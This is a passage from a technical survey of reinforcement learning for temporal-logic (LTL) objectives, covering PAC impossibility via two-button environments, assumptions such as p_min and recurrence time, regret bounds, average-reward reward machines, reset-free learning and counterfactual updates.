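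At each step, the agent's reward is mainly the change in the robustness of its run so far. Over an episode of limited length, these changes add up to the final robustness, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. Let U be the final score after scaling, discounting and any penalties for unsafe steps, and let U* be the highest score that any run can achieve. Runs that violate the specification score at most 0, and runs that satisfy it score at most U*. Hence E[U] ≤ U* · P(satisfied), or

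P(satisfied) ≥ E[U]/U*.

The expected return therefore gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, but a policy with a higher bound can have a lower satisfaction probability. Suppose U* is 2. One policy scores 2 with probability 0.7 and otherwise narrowly fails, with a score of about 0, so its expected score is 1.4 and its bound is 0.7. Another policy always satisfies the specification but scores only 0.5, so its bound is 0.25. Maximizing expected return selects the first policy.

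Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out this problem and show that it disappears in deterministic environments. The agent can then choose the run with the highest score, and if that score is positive, the run satisfies the specification.

They compared satisfaction rates after two million training steps, averaged over 20 training runs. Their full method also uses a curriculum that trains the parts of the tree before the whole. When the agent had to visit a place repeatedly, the full method reached 0.99, a robustness reward without a curriculum reached 1.00, and a reward based on an LDBA reached 0.40. When it had to reach a target in a grid with 14 obstacles, the rates were 0.85, 0.74 and 0.45, in the same order. In a similar task with continuous movement, they were 0.64, 0 and 0.14. Frequent feedback seems to account for most of the advantage over the LDBA reward on the first task, and the curriculum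 for much of it on the last. An agent that rarely succeeds by chance may learn little from the LDBA reward in two million steps, so the low rates do not show that this reward has the wrong optimum.

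## Two environments that no finite amount of data can tell apart

The correct methods so far all have a parameter, such as ζ or γ, whose safe value depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no method can avoid this dependence and still have a PAC guarantee. Under such a guarantee, the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm computes how many samples N it needs from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it returns after N samples has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best possible. Yang and colleagues showed that an algorithm with this guarantee exists for a formula if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true.

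### The red button and the blue button

Both environments have the same three states: a start, a goal and a trap. At the start, the robot can press a red button or a blue one. In environment R, red leads to the goal and blue to the trap, each with probability p; otherwise the robot stays at the start. Environment B swaps the effects of the two buttons. Once the robot reaches the goal or the trap, it stays there. The formula is F goal.

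In both environments, the robot succeeds with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the right button, however small p is. But it can learn which button is right only by seeing a transition out of the start state.

1. Any policy's success probabilities in R and B add up to 1. Both buttons end the wait with the same probability, so the robot's history before the exit has the same distribution in both environments. If the last press was red, the robot succeeds in R and fails in B; if it was blue, the reverse holds. For ε below 1/2, no policy can therefore be within ε of the optimum in both.
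2. If the data contain no exit, they are equally likely in R and B, so the learner's choice of policy cannot depend on the environment. In at least one of the two, it returns a good policy with probability at most 1/2.
3. N samples contain no exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In that environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. To keep this at or below δ, it needs

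N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples for p = 0.1, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever p is, so the algorithm would have to compute the same N for every p, and any N is too small when p is small enough.

The bound also holds for a learner that can sample any action in any state at will. The bound is exact for a learner that knows its environment is either R or B, samples only at the start, and guesses a button at random if it sees no exit.

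### Runs that can still be spoiled or rescued

To extend the argument to other formulas, Yang and colleagues use a classification that Manna and Pnueli introduced in 1987.

| Class | What makes a run satisfy the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | its first H steps, for a fixed H | home ∧ X home |
| Guarantee | something good happens at some point | F goal |
| Safety | nothing bad ever happens | G ¬trap |
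| Obligation | a logical combination of guarantee and safety conditions | F goal ∧ G ¬trap |
| Persistence | a condition fails only finitely often | FG home |
| Recurrence | a condition holds infinitely often | GF charger |
| Reactivity | a logical combination of recurrence and persistence conditions | GF charger ∧ FG dry |

Every LTL formula belongs to the reactivity class. The finitary formulas are exactly those in both the guarantee and safety classes.

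Every formula outside the finitary class has a run whose outcome is not settled after any finite number of steps. For example, a robot that has avoided the trap for a million steps can still enter it, and one that has not yet found the goal can still find it. Yang and colleagues call such a run uncommittable. It consists of a finite beginning followed by a block of labels that repeats forever. After any number of repetitions, a different ending could make a satisfying run violate the formula, or a violating run satisfy it.

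The proof that these runs exist uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. If the formula is not in the guarantee class, the automaton must have a reachable accepting cycle from which it can still reach a rejecting cycle. Otherwise, entering any accepting cycle would settle the formula as true after finitely many steps, putting it in the guarantee class. Repeating the accepting cycle gives a satisfying run that can be turned into a violating one at any time. If the formula is not in the safety class, the same argument with accepting and rejecting exchanged gives a violating run that can be turned into a satisfying one at any time.

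Yang and colleagues build the two-button environments around such a run. For GF charger, the start is a charging station, so the robot charges while it waits. The right button leads with probability p to a room with a charger, where the robot stays forever. The wrong button leads with probability p to a room without one. A run satisfies GF charger exactly when it ends in the room with the charger, and the same bound on N holds. For formulas with longer repeating blocks, the start becomes a loop of states with the block's labels, and the buttons matter only at the end of each round.

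Alur and colleagues proved a related result at about the same time, in the same work as their theorem on reward machines. They consider a safety formula and a robot that can stay in its first room or move permanently to a second. In one environment, each step in the first room has a small probability of taking the robot to an unsafe state. In the other environment, the second room has this risk instead. Their version of the PAC guarantee lets an algorithm keep revising its policy, but limits the total number of bad policies to some N. They make the risk so small that, with probability at least 0.9, 2N + 1 steps give no information about which environment the robot is in. Each of the 2N + 1 policies used in those steps is bad in at least one environment, so more than N of them are bad in the same environment. They prove this for safety and reachability, while the theorem of Yang and colleagues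 covers each non-finitary formula separately.

### Fifteen algorithms with the same weakness

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples as p shrinks. They combined three learning algorithms, including Q-learning, with five rewards from *Mungojerrie*: the plain reward per accepting transition, the reward with two discount factors, the sink, the dense reward and the biased discount. In the two-button environment, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps and varied N from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, they repeated training to estimate how often the learned policy was within ε = 0.1 of the optimum.

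For every p, this frequency rose from near 0 to near 1 as N grew, but smaller values of p required a larger N. All 15 algorithms behaved this way, both here and on a grid where the robot had to reach a goal without getting stuck in a trap. Yang and colleagues say the number of samples needed grows exponentially. However, they divided p by about 3.2 at each step, so growth proportional to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential from one step to the next.

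The theorem already covers all 15 algorithms, so the experiments add little beyond showing that the effect also occurs when the probabilities are not extremely small. A user who doesn't know p cannot tell from N alone whether training has gone on long enough.

### Objectives that depend little on the far future

Suppose the robot only has to reach the goal within 100 steps. This formula is finitary, and with p = 0.000001 the right button succeeds with probability about 0.0001. A learner that picks the wrong button is therefore within 0.0001 of the optimum. In general, missing a transition of probability p lowers the probability of success over H steps by at most about Hp, so a learner loses less by missing transitions that are rarer and harder to find.

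To show that all finitary formulas are learnable, Yang and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton that reaches a verdict within H steps, and give a reward of 1 if the verdict is "true". The expected total reward is then the satisfaction probability. An existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length does the rest, with a number of samples of roughly

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

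where |S| is the number of product states and |A| the number of actions. This can still be large for long formulas, because |S| also counts the automaton's states.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the idea to objectives that give each run a numerical value. It proves that an objective is learnable if a program can compute the value of every run to any desired accuracy. The program must produce its answer after reading finitely many steps of the run. Because each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, a single limit H on the number of steps read works for all runs at a given accuracy. Without such a limit, one could build, step by step, an infinite run on which the program never stops. The learner can proceed as follows.

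1. Compute an H such that everything after step H changes the value by at most ε/3.
2. Replace the rest of each run by a fixed continuation, so that the value depends only on the first H steps.
3. Treat every history of up to H steps as a state, and give the value as a reward at step H.
4. Use a PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length to find a policy within ε/3 of the best for this reward. This policy is within ε of the best for the original objective.

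As with the first proof for discounted LTL, the number of histories makes this algorithm impractical.

Discounted reward machines meet the condition. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, everything after 917 steps contributes at most 0.01. The reward of Bozkurt and colleagues also meets it for any fixed discount factors below 1, although γ = 0.99999 requires about 460,000 steps for the same accuracy. The objective F goal does not meet it, because however large H is, if two runs have not reached the goal after H steps, one can have value 0 and the other value 1.

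The guarantee for a fixed discount applies to the discounted value, not the satisfaction probability. With p = 0.000001, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, the right button has a discounted value of about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 therefore meets the guarantee even if it picks the wrong button, which never reaches the goal.

Yang and colleagues state that their proof also applies to the sink construction of Hahn and colleagues, but this is true only if the learner adds an ordinary discount. Without one, the right button leads to the sink with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0, for every p and every ζ. The lower bound from the two-button environments then also applies to the sink.

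### Knowing the smallest probability

The impossibility proof lets p shrink without limit, so it does not apply if the learner knows a positive lower bound on p_min. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If an action could lead outside a region, 2,995 attempts would reveal this with at least 95% probability. After enough attempts, the learner can work out which transitions are possible and where the end components are. It then only has to estimate the probability of reaching the accepting ones.

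According to Yang and colleagues, an algorithm that Brázdil and others published in 2014 has a PAC guarantee if the user supplies p_min. In 2019, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published a related algorithm that runs within a time budget and returns a policy and the ε it can certify. In the worst case ε is 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy.

Palasamudram and colleagues compute such certificates the same way in their staged method. The learner keeps a lower and an upper bound on each state's value. For example, suppose an action has led to the goal 700 times and to a trap 300 times. At 95% confidence for each estimate, the margin of error is about 0.043, so the probability is at least 0.657 for the goal and at least 0.257 for the trap. The learner counts the remaining 0.086 as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound, so the action's value lies between 0.657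 and 0.743. The learner must first merge end components, as in undiscounted Q-learning.

Knowing p_min is realistic for systems whose randomness comes from their design, such as a protocol that flips fair coins. For a physical robot, it would mean knowing the probability of the rarest fault. If the assumed value is too high, the learner may be unable to detect the error from its data. In a room that leaks with probability 0.000001 per step, 2,995 steps pass without a leak 99.7% of the time. A learner that assumes p_min = 0.001 will then treat the room as safe forever, although the robot is certain to fall out eventually. If the robot will only run for 10,000 steps, the probability that it falls out is about 1%. But then the user could have asked for 10,000 safe steps, which is a finitary formula and needs no assumption about p_min.

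### Knowing how long runs take to settle

A small p_min does not always make a task hard, so *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different measure, the recurrence time T. Under every deterministic memoryless policy, a run of T steps must have probability at least 1 − ε of reaching a region it can no longer leave and visiting every state in it at least twice. In the two-button environments with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000.

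Given T, their algorithm learns a model of the product. It counts an action in a state as known after k samples and assumes that every unknown action leads straight to success.

1. Compute the best policy for the current model.
2. Run it from the start for T steps and update the counts.
3. Stop once all actions in the states that the policy can reach within T steps are known. Otherwise, return to step 1.

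The optimistic assumption makes the policy try unknown actions whenever they could matter. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps during which the algorithm's policy is more than 9ε below the optimum grows at most roughly like |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where a robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19 for ε = 0.05. With δ = 0.1, their formula gives a k of about 71 million samples for each action in each state. Learning took about 40 minutes, and the policy was guaranteed only to be within 0.3 of the optimum with probability at least 0.9. Every policy they observed was optimal, and a second experiment also suggested that much smaller values of k are enough in practice.

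A user who does not know T can bound it using p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For this grid, p_min is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps, although the true value is 19. Knowing p_min is enough for a guarantee in principle, but that guarantee can be useless in practice.

Fu and Topcu had already published a PAC algorithm for temporal logic in 2014, but later papers disagree about what it assumes. Yang and colleagues write that its guarantee depends on the time until the environment reaches a steady state, while Perez and colleagues write that the algorithm requires knowing which transitions are possible. A third paper says it handles only finite-horizon objectives.

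A single slow policy can make the recurrence time large, even if no sensible agent would follow that policy. In 2024, Svoboda and others proposed a measure that avoids this problem, the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses it for two-player games, but the main step is the same for one agent. Suppose some optimal policy has an expected conditional distance of at most L. Then at most a fraction L/H of its successful runs take longer than H steps. With H = 2(L + 1)/ε, cutting runs off after H steps lowers the probability of reaching the target by at most ε/2, and "reach the target within H steps" is a finitary formula.

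Suppose a robot can walk to its goal in 10 steps or enter a side room that it leaves with probability 0.000001 per step. For ε = 0.1, L = 10 gives a horizon of 220 steps. The recurrence time is about three million steps at ε = 0.05, because one possible policy is to stay in the side room. A designer is more likely to be able to estimate how long a good policy should take than how probable the rarest event is. In the two-button environments, however, L is 1/p, so knowing L means knowing p.

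### Bounding the total loss during training

A PAC guarantee concerns the policy at the end of training. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead bound how much the agent loses while it learns. If the best satisfaction probability is v* and the policy in episode k achieves vₖ, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

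Their algorithm's regret grows in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode tends to 0. The algorithm requires a known lower bound on p_min and the ability to reset the environment. An earlier method by Voloshin and others (2022) also required this bound, but it had to be able to sample from any state at will, which is rarely possible with a real robot.

Majumdar and colleagues first treat the task of reaching a goal without entering a trap. In each episode, the learner uses its counts to compute a range of plausible transition probabilities, picks the most favorable ones in that range and follows the best policy for them. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or a deadline passes. Whenever the robot enters a trap, the learner resets it to the start. The learner computes the deadline from the optimistic model and sets it late enough that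 few episodes reach it. In the proof, they count each episode that does as a complete loss.

For other formulas, the learner first uses p_min to determine which transitions are possible. It then builds a product with a Rabin automaton and makes the accepting end components the goal. As written, this step is wrong for some formulas because it rejects every maximal end component that contains a bad state. Suppose a robot can walk back and forth between home and a corridor, and the formula is FG home. The two places form one maximal end component, and the corridor puts the automaton in a bad state. The algorithm would therefore reject the component, even though the robot can satisfy the formula by staying at home. The standard search for smaller accepting end components inside the maximal ones would fix this.

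Their regret bound is also loose. An agent cannot lose more than 1 per episode, so the bound is informative only if it is below K, the number of episodes. With 12 states, four actions, δ = 0.1 and deadlines of at most 50 steps, its largest term falls below K only after about 400 million episodes. Majumdar and colleagues report that, in their own grid experiment, their algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the one by Perez and colleagues.

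Palasamudram and colleagues object that an algorithm with low regret can still use bad policies infinitely often. For example, an algorithm that uses a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one otherwise, has a regret of at most √K after K episodes. A user can still get a good policy by picking one of the K policies at random, since its expected loss is the average regret, R(K)/K.

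### Starting from a belief about the environment

A designer may have a rough idea of which values of p are likely, rather than a strict lower bound. Suppose the designer of the two-button environment thinks there is a 1% chance that p is below 0.000001. With 1.6 million samples at the start, the learner fails with probability at most 0.1 for larger p and at most 0.5 for smaller p. Averaged over the designer's belief, the failure probability is at most about 0.104. This bound holds only on average, so the failure probability can be higher if p is tiny.

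*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) lets the agent plan with such a belief. The belief is added to the product, so that a state records the robot's position, the automaton's state and what the agent believes about the transition probabilities. The agent chooses each action by simulating many possible futures, each in an environment drawn from its belief, so it can value an action for what it would learn by taking it.

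Hau and Abate tested their method on a slippery 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to visit three places in order. It succeeded 99.8% of the time after 75 training episodes, while the model-free method of Hasanbeig and colleagues took 125 episodes to reach 99.5%. Part of this speed came from extra rewards for intermediate steps. Without them, Hau and Abate's method succeeded only 5.7% of the time after 75 episodes. When the agent had to keep visiting two places forever, it completed 4.5 rounds on average, compared with 3.9. These averages measure how often the agent completed a round, not the probability that it satisfied the objective. Hau and Abate give no bound on the number of samples, and their planner maximizes a discounted reward.

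The choice of prior also matters a great deal for infinite runs. Suppose the agent initially considers every leak probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then spends 1,000 steps in a room without a leak. It should expect to survive the next 1,000 steps with probability about 0.5, and the next m steps with probability 1001/(1001 + m). This tends to 0 as m grows, so however long the agent tests a room this way, it assigns probability 0 to staying safe there forever. It can prefer one room to another for G ¬trap only if its prior gives positive probability to a room never leaking.

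## Translating the objective into long-run average reward

Without knowing p_min or a similar quantity, no learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a fixed number of samples. It can still guarantee that all its policies will be optimal from some stage on. The first method with this guarantee for every LTL formula uses the long-run average reward, which does not penalize slow success because it ignores any finite beginning of a run.

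### What an average leaves out

Ignoring the beginning also causes a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Le, Wagner and colleagues, gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, written as ¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol). On the road, the car can drive on or turn in to the station, and from the station it always returns to the road.

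A car that satisfies the formula stops once and then drives on forever, so its average reward is the reward for driving on. A car that never stops has the same average. If rewards depend only on the current transition, no choice of rewards can give the correct behaviour a higher average than never stopping, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

A reward machine solves this by tracking whether there have been zero, one, or more than one visits. It gives a reward of 1 for each step of continued driving after exactly one visit, and 0 otherwise.

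A machine that reads only labels is enough when the objective is to reach a goal or avoid a trap. For the formula GF b, Alur and colleagues proved that no such machine works in every environment.

1. If b holds at every step, the machine eventually repeats a cycle of states, because it has finitely many. The same is true if b never holds. Every cycle with b throughout must have a higher average reward than every cycle without b, since an environment could offer the agent a choice between them. There are finitely many cycles, so the smallest difference is some ε > 0.
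2. Take a cycle without b in a part of the machine that it cannot leave. After many rounds, insert a single b, followed by labels that lead the machine back to the same cycle, and repeat this forever. Now b holds infinitely often, but with enough rounds in between, the average is within ε/2 of the average for the cycle without b.
3. Let one action lead to this sequence with certainty. Let another lead with probability p to a sequence with b at every step, and otherwise to a dead end without b. If p is slightly below 1, the risky action has the higher average reward, although only the other one is certain to satisfy the formula.

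For example, a machine could give a reward of 1 at each step if b has held at least once in the last 100 steps. A loop in which b holds once every 100 steps then averages 1, but a loop in which b holds once every 1,000 steps averages 0.1. The learner would prefer a policy that produces b at every step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never, because its expected average is 0.5. A machine with more states can allow longer gaps between occurrences of b, but only up to some limit.

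### Paying the agent to follow a plan

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine could succeed if it also took the environment's states and actions as input. Le and colleagues proved that it can. Their machine rewards the agent for following a plan under which b keeps recurring, however rarely.

Assume for now that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The designer can then build the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton and find its accepting end components. A reward of 1 for every step in such a component would not ensure that the objective is satisfied. For example, if a robot can stay in a corridor or walk to a charger and back, the corridor and the charger form an accepting end component for GF charger, but the robot would receive the same average reward if it never left the corridor. Le and colleagues therefore construct the machine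 as follows.

1. Shrink the components until each has exactly one action per state. If a state has several actions, keep one that starts a path to a good state of the Rabin pair, and delete the others along with any states that the agent can then no longer reach.
2. List enough of these simple components to cover every state that belongs to one. If a state belongs to several, the earliest on the list determines its prescribed action.
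3. Pay 1 for each step in a covered state. If the agent ever takes a different action there, pay 0 forever.

In the corridor, the prescribed action is now to walk to the charger.

A run has an average reward of 1 if it reaches a covered state and follows the prescribed actions from then on, and 0 otherwise. With probability 1, a run with average reward 1 ends up in one simple component and visits all of it infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula. A policy's average reward therefore never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula.

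Conversely, almost every satisfying run reaches a covered state, where the agent could start following the prescribed actions. So for any policy, there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's satisfaction probability. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and a policy whose average reward is within ε of optimal also has a satisfaction probability within ε of optimal. No sampling-based reduction to discounted reward is robust in this way.

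Suppose "left" leads to a corridor that the robot searches repeatedly, finding a charger with probability 0.001 each time. "Right" leads with probability 0.9 to a room with a charger, where the robot stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. A machine that gives a reward of 1 for each visit to a charger yields averages of about 0.001 for left and 0.9 for right. The machine of Le and colleagues yields 1 and 0.9, which are the satisfaction probabilities.

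The probability of satisfying the formula and the long-run average reward are equal only for policies that follow the prescribed actions. A robot that satisfies the formula by following a different loop may receive no reward.

### Discovering the transitions along the way

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition of the product observed so far. It computes the simple components from this record and gives rewards as before. If the agent deviates from a prescribed action, the rewards stop, but they can resume when the agent discovers a new transition, because the components may have changed.

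In the petrol example, the machine gives no reward at first. When the car first drives on after its one visit, the machine detects the loop and gives a reward of 1 for every later step, unless the car turns in again.

The machine corrects mistakes in its record as it observes more transitions. Suppose a room seems safe, but each step there has a 0.001 probability of leading to a dead end. The machine may give reward for about 1,000 steps before the robot reaches the dead end. It then records that transition and stops treating the room as a component, and the early rewards have no effect on the long-run average. In general, a run that follows a component forever uses each of the component's actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 it reveals every transition that these actions can cause.

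The drawback is that the machine is much larger when the transitions are unknown, because it then needs a state for each possible record rather than just one state more than the automaton. The petrol example has two places, two actions and three automaton states, which allow for up to 24 transitions in the product and about 17 million different sets of them.

### Discount factors that approach 1

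The learner still has to maximize the average reward. Convergence proofs for average-reward algorithms usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The machine's memory violates this assumption, since a car that has stopped twice can never return to the state of having stopped only once. Le and colleagues therefore solve a sequence of discounted problems instead. In stage k, they run a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

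If a policy's average reward is Δ below the best, its discounted return falls short by about Δ/(1 − γ) = kΔ, minus some bounded amount C that it may gain early in the run. Once kΔ − C exceeds the tolerance, a successful stage cannot return this policy. The product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so from some stage on, every successful stage returns an optimal one. The stages' failure probabilities sum to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

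Le and colleagues state this for all memoryless policies, but it can fail for policies that choose actions at random. Suppose one action earns 1 per step forever and another earns 0. A policy that picks the worse action with probability 1/k² in stage k is within the tolerance in every stage but never exactly optimal. The theorem holds if the PAC algorithm returns deterministic policies.

The decisive stage can come very late. In the four-state environment that Alur and colleagues used to argue against discounting, suppose the direct action reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal. The queue always leads to the goal eventually. If the agent leaves it with probability 0.001 per step, the queue has the higher return from stage 113 on, but if that probability is 0.0001, it does so only from stage 1,113 on. Until then, almost every successful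 stage returns the direct action, which fails 90% of the time, so a policy that has stayed the same for a thousand stages can still be wrong.

The learner can compute how many samples each stage takes, but the user cannot know which stage is late enough, because convergence is guaranteed only in the limit. Le and colleagues suggest reusing estimates from earlier stages to save samples, but they did not test the method in experiments.

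### Learning without resets

Most of these methods restart the environment many times during training, which may be impossible for a factory or a robot already in use. Kazemi and colleagues proposed an average-reward method in 2022, and extended it in 2026, that learns from a single unbroken run. It requires two assumptions:

- The environment is communicating, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other.
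- The objective is an absolute liveness property, which means that a satisfying run still satisfies it after one adds any finite beginning. F goal, GF charger and FG home have this property, but G ¬trap does not.

Under these assumptions, the environment is communicating and has no dead ends, so the agent can recover from any mistake, and the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition is therefore much safer than in the earlier examples, where it favoured gambles that could end in a dead end.

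The automaton can still make some choices irreversible. For FG a ∨ FG ¬a, an agent that has chosen the claim "a from now on" can't switch to "¬a from now on". Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton, but not the environment, to its starting state. The agent receives a penalty each time it uses this action. Finitely many resets do no harm, because the objective does not depend on any finite beginning of the run.

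The penalty must be large enough to deter the agent from resetting the automaton forever. Suppose the objective is FG dry ∧ GF charger. A dry circuit passes the charger once every 100 steps, for an average reward of 0.01. A shorter circuit takes 50 steps and passes the charger five times, but crosses a puddle. The agent can claim "dry from now on" after the puddle, collect five rewards and reset the automaton after the next puddle. With a penalty of 1, this averages about 4/51, or 0.08, so the agent keeps crossing the puddle and violates the objective. The penalty has to exceed about 4.5 to prevent this. In general, the safe value depends on how rarely a policy can reset while still resetting infinitely often, which the learner does not know.

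Even with a large penalty, the guarantee covers only memoryless policies on the product. For FG a, an agent could keep a true for one step, then two, then three and so on, with a reset after each stretch. This policy earns the same average reward as keeping a true forever, but it violates the formula.

For learning, Kazemi and colleagues use differential Q-learning, which replaces the discount with an estimate r̄ of the average reward:

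Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − r̄ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learner adjusts r̄ by a fixed multiple of the same correction. The algorithm converges in communicating environments if the step sizes shrink suitably and the learner keeps updating all entries at comparable rates.

They compared their method with the sink construction and the reward with two discount factors on ten models with up to 15,426 product states. In the test without resets, they drew 200 random settings for each method and model and trained with each for 10 million steps. On many models, none of the 200 settings worked for the older methods. On every model, at least one setting of the new method reached a satisfaction probability of 1, though a user would still have to find that setting.

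In a second test, the older methods could restart the environment, and Kazemi and colleagues tuned all three methods by hand. The new method still used no resets and was the fastest on three of the ten models. On the small frozen lake, it took 0.99 seconds, while the sink method took 20.23 and the method with two discount factors took 9.88. On a double grid with 5,183 product states, it took 16.43 seconds, while the older methods took 3.45 and 3.09, respectively. One model needed a penalty of 150 instead of the default of 1.

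Average reward also changes the outcome when the agent has a second goal. Suppose a robot must visit a charger infinitely often but earns 1 for each step it stays elsewhere. Under discounting, no policy is optimal, as in the similar example for omega-regular reward machines. Under average reward, a robot that lets the gaps between visits grow forever earns the full average of 1 and still satisfies the formula. The robot needs unlimited memory to keep track of these ever longer gaps.

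To find a nearly optimal policy with finite memory, Kazemi and colleagues let the agent collect its ordinary reward most of the time. At each step, a second phase begins with a small probability β, and the agent then earns less until it takes an accepting transition. Reducing β toward 0 after learning turns the policy into an optimal one with unlimited memory. In seven case studies, all the learned policies satisfied the objective with probability 1, and in a two-state version of the example above, the average reward was 0.999.

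### Stages without rewards

The staged method of Palasamudram and colleagues uses no rewards. In stage k, the assumed lower bound on p_min, the error tolerance and the failure probability are all 1/2ᵏ. While simulating runs, the learner mostly follows the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but sometimes picks an action at random. It accepts a region as closed once it has taken enough samples to reveal any exit of probability 1/2ᵏ or more. It then derives a policy from lower and upper bounds on each state's value, as described earlier.

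The policy has a PAC guarantee once 1/2ᵏ is no larger than p_min. When 1/2ᵏ is also smaller than the gap between the best and second-best success probabilities, any policy within the tolerance is optimal. If p_min is 0.001 and the gap is 0.5, both conditions first hold at stage 10. The failure probabilities add up to 1, so only finitely many stages fail, again with probability 1.

Le and colleagues' theorem already states that every policy is optimal from some stage on, which is correct for deterministic policies, although Palasamudram and colleagues write that Le and colleagues proved only that the values converge. The new analysis mainly clarifies which properties of the environment determine that stage. It also gives a lower bound on the gap for environments in which every policy eventually stops. With three states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸,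 which would put the stage at 58 in the worst case.

The proof requires far too many simulations to run in practice. Suppose an environment has four states and two actions, and the learner picks a random action half of the time. At stage 10, the proof allows for a transition that occurs only once in about 280 trillion simulations, and the learner has to see it many times. The program that Palasamudram and colleagues tested therefore uses far fewer simulations. It also cuts off runs that seem stuck and stops when the bounds no longer improve enough, so the experiments do not test the algorithm that has the guarantee.

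They ran the program ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, with a 36-hour limit per run. Five of the results follow.

| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers (sharing forks) | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin (mutual exclusion) | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
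| CSMA (sharing a network) | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Pacman (a maze game) | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Zeroconf (choosing network addresses) | 670 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

The median was stage 2, and on the Rabin benchmark the learner had explored only 3.9% of the states. The learner found good policies long before the bounds became tight. For the dining philosophers, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Zeroconf provides little evidence about learning because its best probability rounds to 0. In all nine cases, the researchers could also compare the policy with a known best value, which an ordinary user would not have.

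Waiting for the bounds to meet does not solve this problem, because they can meet at the wrong value. In the two-button environment with p = 0.000001, suppose that at stage 10 the learner allows an error of 0.001 for each button. It then needs about 7,070 presses of each to conclude that neither leads out of the start. With probability about 0.986, none of these presses leads out, so the learner treats the start as a closed region and sets both bounds to 0, although the correct value is 1. The assumed p_min is small enough only from stage 20 on.

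## Using the automaton to learn faster, and to follow new formulas

Most of the rewards so far arrive only at accepting transitions, which an untrained agent rarely reaches. Suppose a robot must repeatedly visit rooms a, b, c and d in order, and the automaton accepts once per round. If random exploration finds each next room with probability 0.1 before the episode ends, the robot completes a round in about one episode out of 10,000. Under the sink reward with ζ = 0.99, only one completed round in a hundred earns a reward. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues that the methods with guarantees are impractical because they need too many samples and it is unclear how to set their parameters.

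The learner knows the automaton but not the environment, so it can compute the transitions from every automaton state on any label. Several methods use this to learn from fewer steps.

### Updating every automaton state at once

Suppose the robot walks into room d before visiting any other room. The automaton's state doesn't change, because only a would advance it. But if the robot had already visited a, b and c, the same step would have completed the round, and the learner can make the Q-learning update for that case too. After each real step from s to s′, the learner goes through every automaton state q, looks up the state that follows q on the observed label, computes the reward and updates the entry for (s, q). Researchers call these extra updates counterfactual experience.

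The robot can now learn the way to each room separately. Visits to d give a positive value to states in which only d is left to visit. Once this value has spread back to room c, visits to c pass it on to states in which c and d are left, and so on. The robot can learn the whole round before it has completed one.

Counterfactual updates provably leave the optimal policy unchanged. The environment's next state does not depend on the automaton's state, so the extra steps have the same probabilities as real ones, and Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose. But the updates cannot correct a wrong reward. They also add no new information about the environment, so they do not help in the two-button environment, where the difficulty is observing a rare transition even once.

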